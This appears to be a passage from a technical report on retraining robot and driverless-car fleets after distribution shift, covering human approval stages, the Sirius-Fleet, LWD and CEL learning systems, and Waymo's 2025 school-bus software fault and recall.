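An operator can also retrain only the affected robots. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a server decides whether to retrain, which devices take part and which model parameters to update. Our operator might retrain only for the warehouse that receives glossy bags, but it would then have to test and monitor two versions of the software.

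Retraining sometimes produces a worse model than the one already in use. If only 80 per cent of retrained models pass their tests and the operator pays in full for each attempt, a usable model costs $250,000 on average, and the best interval between retrainings grows from 126 to 141 days.

A bad model that passes the tests is more expensive. If it raises the failure rate from 3 to 5 per cent, it costs $5,000 a day across the whole fleet. A staged rollout, which releases software to a growing share of the fleet with checks between steps, can catch this early. Ten robots together make 5,000 picks a day, so the operator would see about 250 failures instead of 150, far more than chance would explain, and the extra failures would cost $50. A rise from 3 to 3.1 per cent is much harder to detect because it takes about 260,000 picks to show clearly, or 52 days on ten robots and about five days on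 a hundred.

### Harm that an average hides

The failures considered so far have been dropped or missed items. Suppose the shift also makes an arm more likely to hit a worker, with one serious injury expected per 500 million picks. The fleet would then injure someone about once in 1,000 days. If the operator prices an injury at $1 million, the expected cost is $1,000 a day, the same as 2,000 extra dropped items. Over the 100 days to the next scheduled retraining, that is $100,000, less than the price of retraining. An operator comparing only these costs would therefore wait, and accept about a 10 per cent chance of a serious injury in that time.

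A higher price for injuries would change the answer, but the operator also doesn't know the injury rate. After 100 days and 50 million picks without an injury, the true rate could be as high as three in 50 million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Injuries could therefore cost anywhere from nothing to $30,000 a day, which is six times the cost of the glossy bags.

For this reason the operator should set a safety limit in advance, based on something that happens more often than injuries, such as an arm coming too close to a person. When the robots cross that limit, the operator should restrict them at once, for example by slowing them down or keeping people out of their area. It can calculate the value of retraining afterwards. Even if the operator decided to retrain immediately, the old model would keep running and endangering workers while people collected data and tested the new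 one, which might take 30 days.

Restricting the robots also makes the retraining calculation more reliable, because the operator can measure the loss from slower work directly instead of guessing the probability and cost of an injury. If slower work costs $4,000 a day, retraining that lets the robots safely return to full speed pays for itself in 50 days. If no restriction removes the danger, the operator has to withdraw the robots.

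### An automatic pipeline and its approvals

Microsoft's Physical AI Toolchain for robot developers includes a published design for a pipeline that would connect shift alerts to retraining. In the design, described in *Fleet Intelligence*, software on each robot sends health data and measurements of the policy's performance to a cloud service for analysis across the fleet. Statistical monitors check for a decline in performance, and a trigger can then start the training pipeline.

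A separate part of the toolchain handles release. Microsoft describes testing the policy in simulation, with some tests running it on the same type of computer that the robot uses. After the new version enters a registry, other software prepares it for the robots, and a gating service approves its installation on the operator's schedule.

Much of this is still a plan. White (2026), in *Tiered Architecture Proposal*, a draft for the project dated June 2026, counted no Python files and four placeholder specifications in the part meant for shift detection and retraining. The draft sets out four stages of automation:

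| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gated retraining | Reports signals | When to retrain |
| Human in the loop | Proposes when to retrain and on what data | Whether to approve each cycle |
| Continual learning | Retrains on a schedule or trigger | Whether to release the result |
| Autonomous closed loop | Detects shift, retrains, checks and releases | Nothing in the individual cycle |

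Only the second stage existed, as an ad hoc experiment. White recommends that operators stay with the first two stages, because a fully automatic loop can build degraded behaviour into the next training set. For example, robots with worn suction cups might start pressing harder on every item. If the pipeline used their recent picks as good examples, the whole fleet would learn to press harder, including robots with new cups.

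A person should approve the data before training starts, after checking that retraining can fix the cause. Someone also needs to approve the release, and should look at results on rare, dangerous tasks separately from the average failure rate. Lifting a safety restriction needs a third approval, based on evidence that the danger has gone. Imposing the restriction should need no approval, since waiting would leave workers exposed.

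## Robot arms retrained on their own deployments: Sirius-Fleet, LWD and CEL

Much of Microsoft's pipeline is still a plan, but researchers have already run robot arms that are retrained on data from their own work. Three of these systems differ mainly in what they need from people. In Sirius-Fleet, people take over when an alarm warns of trouble, and the robots learn to imitate them. In Learning While Deploying (LWD), people also take over, but the software judges both human and robot actions by whether the task succeeded. In Collective Experience Learning (CEL), people give demonstrations and corrections at first, then only mark each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. All three systems retrain without waiting for a shift alert.

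### An alarm that calls a person

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which works in rounds. All the arms run the same policy. After each round, the researchers train a new policy and new alarms on the data collected so far. People have to watch every run in the first round because there are no human takeovers yet to train an alarm on.

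The alarms rely on a visual world model, a network that has learned from recordings of robots at work to predict what the cameras will see next. It turns each picture into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embeddings for the next 20 time steps. It makes 20 such predictions each time, because the same situation can develop in several ways. Two predictors then examine them:

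- The failure predictor is a classifier trained separately for each task. Its examples of failure are the stretches of robot behaviour just before a person took over, so it gives an alarm when the predicted future resembles one of those.
- The unfamiliarity predictor needs no examples of failure. It sorts the embeddings from past runs into clusters and gives an alarm when the predicted embeddings are, on average, too far from the nearest cluster centre.

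The failure predictor can detect a familiar problem, such as a gripper that isn't aiming at the mug, while the unfamiliarity predictor is meant for situations the robot hasn't encountered. On five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues compared the alarms with the moments when a person watching the whole run chose to step in. Agreement was higher with both predictors than with either alone, but it ranged from 99 per cent for placing a coffee mug to 45 per cent for turning off a tap.

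The unfamiliarity threshold depends on how much help the robot has needed with the task. It is a percentile of the distances found in ordinary data. If u is the share of time the robot works without human control, the percentile is

θ = 95.2 − 17.7e^(−3.2u)

When a person is in control half the time, θ is 91.6, so the predictor flags any embedding further from its cluster than 91.6 per cent of ordinary ones. When the robot always works alone, θ rises to 94.5 and alarms become rarer. The published formula has the human share in the exponent, but that would make the alarm more sensitive as the robot improved, the opposite of what the researchers describe. The failure predictor adapts by retraining on the latest round of takeovers, which reflect what people currently consider risky.

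The weakness of this adaptation is that, from the second round on, people watch only when an alarm goes off. If the alarm misses failures, people take over less often, u rises, and the threshold loosens further. An operator would have to check some runs at random to find these failures, as with the missed glare in the imaginary car fleet.

Like Tesla's visibility warnings, these alarms are not shift alerts. Even at the loosest setting, about 5.5 per cent of ordinary embeddings fall beyond the threshold, which may be acceptable when someone only has to glance at a screen after each alarm.

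### From a takeover to a new policy

After an alarm, a person looks at what the robot is doing and can take control remotely. The system records which movements came from the person and which from the policy. It trains the next policy on data from all the rounds, giving some of it more weight. Takeovers are useful because they show what to do in situations the old policy was handling badly, which ordinary demonstrations may never include.

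Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks with real Franka arms, such as putting bread on a plate, and on 12 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Round | Real arms alone | Real arms with help | Simulated arms alone | Simulated arms with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | | 27.2% | |
| 2 | 52.5% | 92.5% | 35.6% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 96.3% | 40.3% | 95.8% |

The success rates above 95 per cent therefore include human help. The researchers also report efficiency, defined as the success rate divided by one plus the relative amount of human effort. Solving for human effort from their figures for the real arms gives 100 per cent in the first round, about 37 per cent in the second and 24 per cent in the third. At 24 per cent, one person could keep up with about four arms at most, and fewer if several needed help at once.

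Fleet-DAgger (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides a limited number of human supervisors among many robots. It gives each robot a priority score, based for example on how unfamiliar its situation is and how likely it is to fail, and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. The supervisors' corrections train the robots' shared policy. If ten robots need help and only two people are free, eight have to wait or carry on alone, so each robot still needs a safe way to stop.

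### LWD: one policy for 16 robots

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy for 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks. Four tasks involve restocking a grocery shop. The others are making tea, fruit juice and cocktails and packing shoes, which usually take three to five minutes each. LWD uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the results of actions and not only by imitation. Training goes through these steps:

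1. The policy learns to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations.
2. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how likely a run is to succeed, given the camera pictures, the instruction and the robot's next second of movement. It trains on 652 hours of stored data, about a third of it from failed runs or from sessions in which people deliberately explored failures.
3. Training moves the policy towards movements that the critic rates more highly, while keeping it close to the imitation policy.
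4. The robots work with the resulting policy, and a person takes over when a run needs correcting.
5. The critic and the policy continue training on a roughly equal mix of stored and new data. After every 50 training steps the robots receive the latest policy, which they load between runs.

A run earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the critic has to work backwards from the outcome to estimate the value of earlier steps. If runs in which the leaves get into the teapot often succeed, the critic raises its estimate for that situation, and then for the movements that led to it.

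The critic's training also uses an estimate of the range of values in each situation. If one way of gripping a lid nearly always works and another nearly always fails, a single number in the middle would hide the good one. Training uses a fairly high value from the range when the estimate is certain and a lower one when it is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the range with a single number, the final score on the long tasks was 0.78 instead of 0.91.

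Human takeovers are stored with the robots' own movements and rewarded in the same way, so the robots don't automatically learn to imitate a clumsy correction from an attempt that later fails. In one eight-hour run with 16 robots, new data typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

The gains come partly from the stored data and partly from four hours of work by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours.

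| Task | Imitation only | After training on stored data | After four hours with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restocking a freezer | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Restocking an open cooler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Making tea | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Making fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Making cocktails | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
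| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Twelve of the 19 points gained on average came before the fleet started work. The fleet's contribution was larger on the long tasks, where it raised the average from 0.79 to 0.91. The final policy finished these tasks about 24 seconds faster than the imitation policy.

In the 95 per cent average, each grocery run counts as a success or a failure, but the score for a long task is itself an average over its five to eight steps, with half marks for a step that has a small flaw or needs one retry. The average is therefore not the share of tasks that the robots completed. A robot that succeeds at each step of a six-step task 91 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, completes the whole task only 57 per cent of the time.

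### CEL: failures that select successes

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, dispense with human takeovers in the last stage of training. They used up to 96 robots of one model at a single site and trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. Every policy started with human demonstrations, followed by a stage in which people corrected the robots. From then on, the policy learned only from the robots' own movements, in these steps:

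1. An operator marks each run as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful runs go into a shared store. From a failed run, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds that stops a third of a second before the end, to leave out anything that happened after the failure.
3. The software compares the clip with every stored success, using both the camera pictures and the positions of the robot's joints. In each success it finds the stretch that matches best, which may last up to twice as long as the clip.
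4. It picks the ten successes with the closest matches and extends each matching stretch by a second at both ends.
5. Training draws on these stretches more often than on the rest of the store, and the policy learns to imitate them. It never imitates the failed movements.

Each piece, about a second long, starts with a priority of 0.5, and training picks pieces in proportion to their priority. Whenever a failure leads to a retrieval, all existing priorities fall by 12 per cent, and each piece that lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch then gains 1. After one retrieval, a new piece therefore has a priority of 1.44 if it was retrieved and 0.44 if it was not, so training picks a retrieved piece about 3.3 times as often. If the same piece were retrieved after every failure, its priority would level off at about 8.3.

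The extra weight helps when most of a task already works. Packing a phone, for example, takes ten steps. If the robots do nine of them well but often drop the lid, random picking devotes most of the training to steps that need no improvement. When one robot drops a lid, CEL retrieves successful lid placements, possibly from other robots. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7 per cent success at packaging, while random picking from the same kind of store reached 64.2 per cent.

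The method works less well if the mistake happened long before the end of the run. If a robot nudges the box out of place in the first minute and the lid doesn't fit in the third, the clip shows the lid not fitting but leaves out the nudge that caused it.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. For comparison, six people did the tasks by remote control.

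| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Packaging succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 94 and 99.5 per cent. The gain on flowers was one extra success, which is too little to show an improvement.

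CEL also did better on every task than RECAP and RLT, two other methods of learning from experience. But for phone packaging, RECAP had 458 newly collected runs and RLT had about 40, while CEL had 9,834 from its 96 robots. With 16 robots, CEL was only slightly ahead of RLT, at 86.7 per cent against 85.0, so much of its final advantage may come from the amount of data.

Those 9,834 runs took just under seven working hours, or about 24 runs a minute. If labelling a run and resetting its scene took a person one minute, the work would have occupied about 24 people for the whole period. The operators also had to watch for danger. CEL therefore replaces skilled remote control with a large amount of simpler work. Automatic labelling could reduce that work, but if it marked a failure as a success, the whole fleet would be trained to imitate the failure.

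### Corrections that make a policy worse

The correction stage before CEL's self-training raised average success across the five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent. But when people corrected only one robot, success at charging a phone fell from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent, and success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

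More corrections did not always help. The policy for the stool reached 80 per cent with eight robots but 63.3 per cent with 16. In the LWD experiments, a policy that learned by imitating corrections and successful runs scored 0.60 at making tea, down from 0.64. Wang and colleagues think inconsistent corrections are a likely reason.

When the six operators controlled the robots, their success rates at phone packaging ranged from 25 to 95 per cent, so Yu and colleagues filtered the corrections. They used a piece of movement only if a person had controlled all of it, and they discarded the first moments after each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

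The moment when an operator takes over is also an uncertain label for failure. If a cautious operator takes over from a robot that would have recovered by itself, Sirius-Fleet still treats the preceding movements as a failure. Its tests involved five operators, and a policy or alarm trained with one group may suit another less well. Fleet managers could have several people judge the same recordings to see how much they disagree.

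### Skills lost in retraining

A network can lose an old skill while training on new data, which researchers call forgetting. CEL's results show that a policy can get worse even if it imitates only successful runs. The researchers kept the collection time per robot the same, so smaller fleets supplied less data. The policy for phone packaging started at 79.2 per cent.

| Robots in training | Success at phone packaging |
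|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

On all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than it started with, although for flowers and T-shirts the difference was only two or three trials out of 120. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may not be varied enough to match its failures. They also prove that a small enough update improves the policy if, among other assumptions, the stored successes come from the current policy. The proof covers only a single update, so it does not rule out a decline over thousands.

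Forgetting may have contributed to these declines. CEL's store keeps only recent successes and doesn't include the demonstrations and corrections from the earlier stages. Going by the published settings, it holds about 100 packaging runs for every four robots, and the fleet replaces these in roughly two hours, so by late afternoon the store would have no examples recorded in morning light.

LWD takes about half of its training data from the older store. While the fleet is working, it also does not update the part of the policy that interprets images and language. Performance did not drop on any of its eight tasks during the fleet stage, but the researchers did not test LWD without the old data, so the old data may not be the reason. Sirius-Fleet also keeps the data from earlier rounds, and its success rate rose on most but not all of the simulated tasks.

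All these measurements are of tasks that were still part of the training. A policy that has improved at making tea might have become worse at something it could do before, such as wiping a table. To find out, an operator would have to test each new policy on a fixed list of old skills.

### What a shift alert adds when training never stops

A fleet that retrains every few minutes doesn't need an alert to start retraining. But continuous training doesn't show why results have changed, and some causes lie outside the policy. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 usually succeeded, while robots 6 and 7 usually failed. All four used the same policy, apart from small differences in when each received an update, so the cause may be the robots themselves, their workstations or the way people reset the scenes.

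CEL treated the failures of robots 6 and 7 like any others when selecting training examples. If a loose gripper caused them, the whole fleet would have spent time practising a step that the healthy robots already did well. With a separate monitor for each robot, operators could have sent a mechanic instead. The system did detect 30 faults on 22 robots, but these were interruptions, such as lost network connections and flat batteries, rather than poor work.

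An alert would also help when the robots have no relevant successes to learn from. Suppose a supplier introduces a phone case so slippery that no robot can pick it up. When a robot fails with the new case, the system can retrieve only successes with the old one, and training on those may not help. After an alert, the operator could review the runs and ask people for a few demonstrations of picking up the new case.

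A detector that compares recent pictures with older ones may report a shift when nothing in the room has changed, because each new policy also changes the pictures. For example, the arms might start approaching the box from a lower angle. The operator could avoid these false alerts by testing only the first picture of each run, taken after the reset and before the arm moves, but this would miss changes that appear only during the task, such as a stiffer lid.

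The operator could also keep one old policy frozen and use it in a small random share of runs to tell a change in the surroundings from a change in the policy.

| Success with the frozen policy | Success with the current policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Conditions have changed, and retraining has not made up for it |
| Falls | Steady | Conditions have changed, and retraining has made up for it |
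| Steady | Falls | Retraining has made the policy worse |

CEL's software already records which version of the policy computed each action, so the comparison would need little extra equipment. If the original, frozen policy were used for 1 per cent of the runs in a day like the 96-robot one, there would be about 98 such runs and about 19 additional failures. That many runs would be enough to detect a fall in the policy's success rate from 79 to 60 per cent, but not a fall to 75.

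A shift alert could also help protect old data. If conditions may soon return to normal, the operator can pause the deletion of earlier successes from the data store until someone has found the cause of the shift.

### Tests missing from all three systems

Sirius-Fleet, LWD and CEL have shown that retraining a policy on robots' own deployments can improve it, but their tests leave out much of what an operator would need to know before relying on these systems.

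| System | Changed conditions | Loss of old skills | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius-Fleet | No deliberate change between rounds | Success on each trained task after every round | Tests of each new policy, with no stated pass mark |
| LWD | Varied objects, layouts and instructions, but no deliberate change during training | Scores on all eight trained tasks | None described |
| CEL | Two robots outside the training fleet, of the same model | Success on the one task each policy learns | None described |

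Trying CEL on two new robots is a real test, because individual robots differ in calibration and wear. But in the T-shirt task, for example, the robots were trained and tested on the same three colours. To test adaptation properly, researchers could switch a fleet to a new phone case halfway through training and measure how far the success rate falls and how long it takes to recover. They could then bring back the old case to see whether the policy still handles it.

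The lack of a described release check matters more when updates are frequent. LWD sends out a new policy every 50 training steps and CEL every 500. More frequent updates don't necessarily improve results, since CEL with 16 robots reached 75.0 per cent when it updated every 100 steps and 86.7 per cent when it updated every 500. In a laboratory with people watching, a bad update may cause only some failed runs, but in a warehouse it could make many arms move dangerously at about the same time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety while the robots are working.

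An operator could not repeat CEL's full evaluation for every update, because 120 packaging trials on two robots take around four hours at about four minutes per run. The operator could instead release a new policy once a day, after those trials and a test of old skills, and give it to a few robots first.

Even after 120 trials without a dangerous movement, such movements could still occur in up to 2.5 per cent of runs (at 95 per cent confidence), so the operator also needs speed and force limits that retraining cannot change.

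## Waymo and school buses: a fault introduced by a software update

In autumn 2025 Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, installed a faulty software update on its driverless taxis. After the update, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove past while its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side, was still out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so unlike Tesla it could install a fix or ground the fleet without involving customers.

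### An old rule and a new prediction method

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is in another vehicle's way, the car moves. The calculation depends on predicting what the other vehicle will do next, because the car is only in a bus's way if the bus is about to move.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict the intentions of other road users. With the new method, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and an existing rule then made it drive on. Neither the rule nor the new method would necessarily have looked faulty by itself, because the rule had caused no such trouble before and the method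 may well have made better predictions on average.

Waymo reported no collisions and wrote that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians still worked while the cars were passing buses. That reduces the danger, but a car may not have enough room to stop if a child runs out from behind a bus, even if the car detects the child immediately.

### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
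|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it on most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in the rate of passings, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release the fix urgently, outside its normal schedule |
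| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. It decided on a fix 38 days after the first known event and finished updating the fleet 18 days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week, or some 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

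Waymo's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. The October analysis compared rates over many trips, which made it much closer to a shift alert than the detection of one anomalous passing, although Waymo doesn't mention a preset threshold.

Waymo was also under outside pressure by then. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving round a school bus in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. We therefore can't tell whether Waymo's monitoring alone would have led to a fix as quickly. NHTSA dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September too, but says the car stopped at a side street and then drove round the front of the bus, so this may have been a different event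 from the one in Waymo's report.

### A bad update or a new school year

Waymo's account describes a regression, as in Amazon's Oregon drone crashes. But American schools reopen in August, so Waymo's cars would have met many more school buses that autumn than in July even without the update. More encounters would lead to more passings, so a simple count of passings can't separate the effect of schools reopening from that of a fault in the update.

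The operator needs the number of passings per encounter with a stopped bus, separately for each software version. The figures below are invented.

| Period | Software | Encounters with stopped buses | Passings | Passings per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Old | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Late August | Old | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Late September | Old | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Late September | New | 15,000 | 75 | 5 |

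Between July and late August, the number of times the cars pass stopped school buses rises twentyfold, although the cars drive no worse. This is a distribution shift, because stopped buses make up a larger share of what the cars encounter. In late September, cars with the old and new software drive the same streets in the same weeks, and those with the new version pass stopped buses five times as often. The update is the likely cause, provided the operator chose at random which cars received it first.

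A detector that monitored only the camera pictures might have raised an alert in August, when the buses came back, and none in September. Retraining on the new pictures would then have addressed the buses' return rather than the software update that introduced the fault.

Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which supports the diagnosis of a regression, but the release can't account for every time a car passed a stopped bus. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), which suggests that at least one came before August. Waymo has not published its rates, but it describes them as increased, so its cars must occasionally have passed stopped buses before the release.

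On 3 December, NHTSA requested most of the data needed to compare incident rates between software versions. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how many stopped school buses each vehicle has encountered, which software version was running at each incident, and when Waymo made each relevant change. But it asks for only one total of encounters per vehicle, and a vehicle may have run several versions, so investigators would still have to split each total by version to calculate the rates.

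### Regression tests, staged rollout and rollback

A regression test repeats a situation that earlier software handled correctly and checks that new software still handles it correctly. For this fault, engineers could simulate a car near a stopped school bus and pass the software only if the car waits until the bus retracts its stop arm. The simulation would have to continue after the car stopped, because a test that ended there would have missed the fault. It would also have to include the complete driving software. A test of the prediction method alone could show an occasional wrong prediction, but not that an old rule would turn it into a dangerous movement.

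Engineers need to simulate many bus encounters to find a rare fault. If the new software fails in five encounters out of 1,000, as in the invented table, they need about 600 varied encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They could vary the position of the car, the width of the road and the traffic behind the car, since all of these may affect whether the software classifies the car as being in the way. Waymo doesn't say which tests it ran on the August release.

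A staged rollout can catch faults that the tests missed, but how well it works depends on how often the first cars to get the new software meet the relevant hazard. If those cars have the faulty software and meet only 100 stopped buses, there is a 61 per cent chance that they pass none of them illegally. Over 2,000 encounters, they would be expected to make ten illegal passes, compared with two without the fault, and the difference would be easy to notice.

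Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known event came about a week after that. Either the first cars to get the release met few stopped school buses, or nobody noticed how they behaved around them. To guard against this, an operator could require a minimum number of encounters with each rare hazard, as well as a minimum number of days or miles, before extending a release to more cars.

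Staging an update is harder to justify when the repair is urgent. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix, during which some cars still had the known fault. But a hurried fix can introduce a new fault, and one installed on 3,067 cars in one night could be worse than the original. Staging also lets the operator compare cars with and without the fix on the same streets.

In a rollback, the operator reinstalls the previous version. The operator can do this without knowing the cause of a fault, as long as it knows the old version performed better, so Waymo could in principle have started a rollback before its engineers finished their analysis in October. But a rollback also removes the release's other changes, which may include safety improvements, and the old version must still work with the current maps and hardware. Nor would a rollback have fixed whatever caused the passings that occurred with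 earlier software.

Waymo wrote a new fix and doesn't say whether it considered rolling back the update. Cars with the fix no longer prioritise clearing the way over waiting for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo also improved other aspects of how its cars behave around school buses, but doesn't say whether it corrected the prediction method. If it didn't, a car might still wrongly calculate that it is blocking a bus, but it should wait anyway.

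### The school district's evidence

The Austin Independent School District in Texas learned of the problem after the Atlanta case, when its police reviewed recordings from the cameras that film drivers who pass its buses. They found violations going back to the start of term. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

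Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where schools had no documented violations around their buses, according to Education Week (2026). But a district that has no bus cameras, or hasn't searched its recordings, could have the same problem without knowing it. Tesla's visibility detector has a similar limitation, since it can't count glare it fails to detect.

By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. The district's lawyers wrote in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that one car had passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo's assurance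 was premature, because 5 November was only the first day of the rollout. Some or all of the five cars may not have had the fix yet, so the five violations are weak evidence of whether it worked.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This restriction would have covered about a third of the day. It would have protected children even if engineers had not found every reason the cars were illegally passing school buses. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. Waymo might have found a narrower restriction easier to accept, such as keeping its cars off bus routes during those hours.

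Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". He said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first term did not receive a second ticket. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets far fewer stopped buses than a fleet does, so might avoid a second ticket without having learned anything. Pickford is right, though, that paying a fine doesn't change a car's behaviour, and every car that runs the software can repeat the mistake until Waymo changes it.

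### The Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release the urgent fix, and began analysing how much risk the fault added. The company's Safety Board reviewed the case on 2 December, including the rates at which human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct the recall.

This division lets engineers repair the cars without waiting for a formal decision about a safety defect. Every affected car had received the fix two weeks before the Safety Board met. The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the fault, its cause and the remedy on the public record.

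Waymo knew the cause for at least six days, from 30 October to 5 November, before it began to install the fix. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near schools in that period. The Field Safety Committee can impose restrictions, and Waymo (2026) reports that it restricted freeway driving in a later case while the company looked for the causes. The Safety Board again made the recall decision. Waymo doesn't explain in the school-bus report how either body weighs the danger of continued driving against the drawbacks of stopping.

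### Better than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the updates had brought its cars "to a level better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). He also cited Waymo's overall record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. NPR notes that two independent analyses support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. But a good crash record doesn't show how often the cars pass stopped school buses, because doing so rarely causes a crash.

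Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. Austin's district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it began working with the camera company BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Over a 36-week school year, that is about 194 a week, of which Waymo's 1.5 would be 0.8 per cent. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.8 per cent of the traffic that met stopped buses. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

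An operator that compares its cars only with human drivers also can't tell whether an update made the cars worse. In the invented example, cars with the new software pass five buses in every 1,000. If human drivers passed ten, the cars would still be better than people but five times worse than in August.

### Violations after the fix

Violations continued after 17 November, so the update had not solved the whole problem. According to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district wrote that a Waymo passed an Austin bus on 1 December after the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin lists three more violations in December and one on 12 January. The four violations in the month after the district's letter amount to about one a week, compared with an earlier average of 1.5.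 That difference could easily be due to chance, so these figures don't show that the fix helped.

They don't show that the original fault had survived either, because a car can pass a bus for other reasons. The incident of 12 January, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this sequence:

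1. A Waymo with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up students, and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

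Here the car stopped correctly, then drove on because an assistant wrongly answered "No". The November fix concerned cars that moved to avoid being in the way, so it might not have prevented this. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm such an answer, or have the software ignore a "No" while the cameras still detect a stop arm. To cover this case, a regression test would also have to include wrong answers from assistants. The restriction the district had asked for would have kept the car off the road at 7:55 a.m., when the incident happened.

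Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, in clear weather and daylight, so human drivers set a low benchmark on that street.

The Texas Tribune reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, after the fix, apparently to help its cars recognise them. Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB began investigating it too, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

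### The inquiry of November 2026

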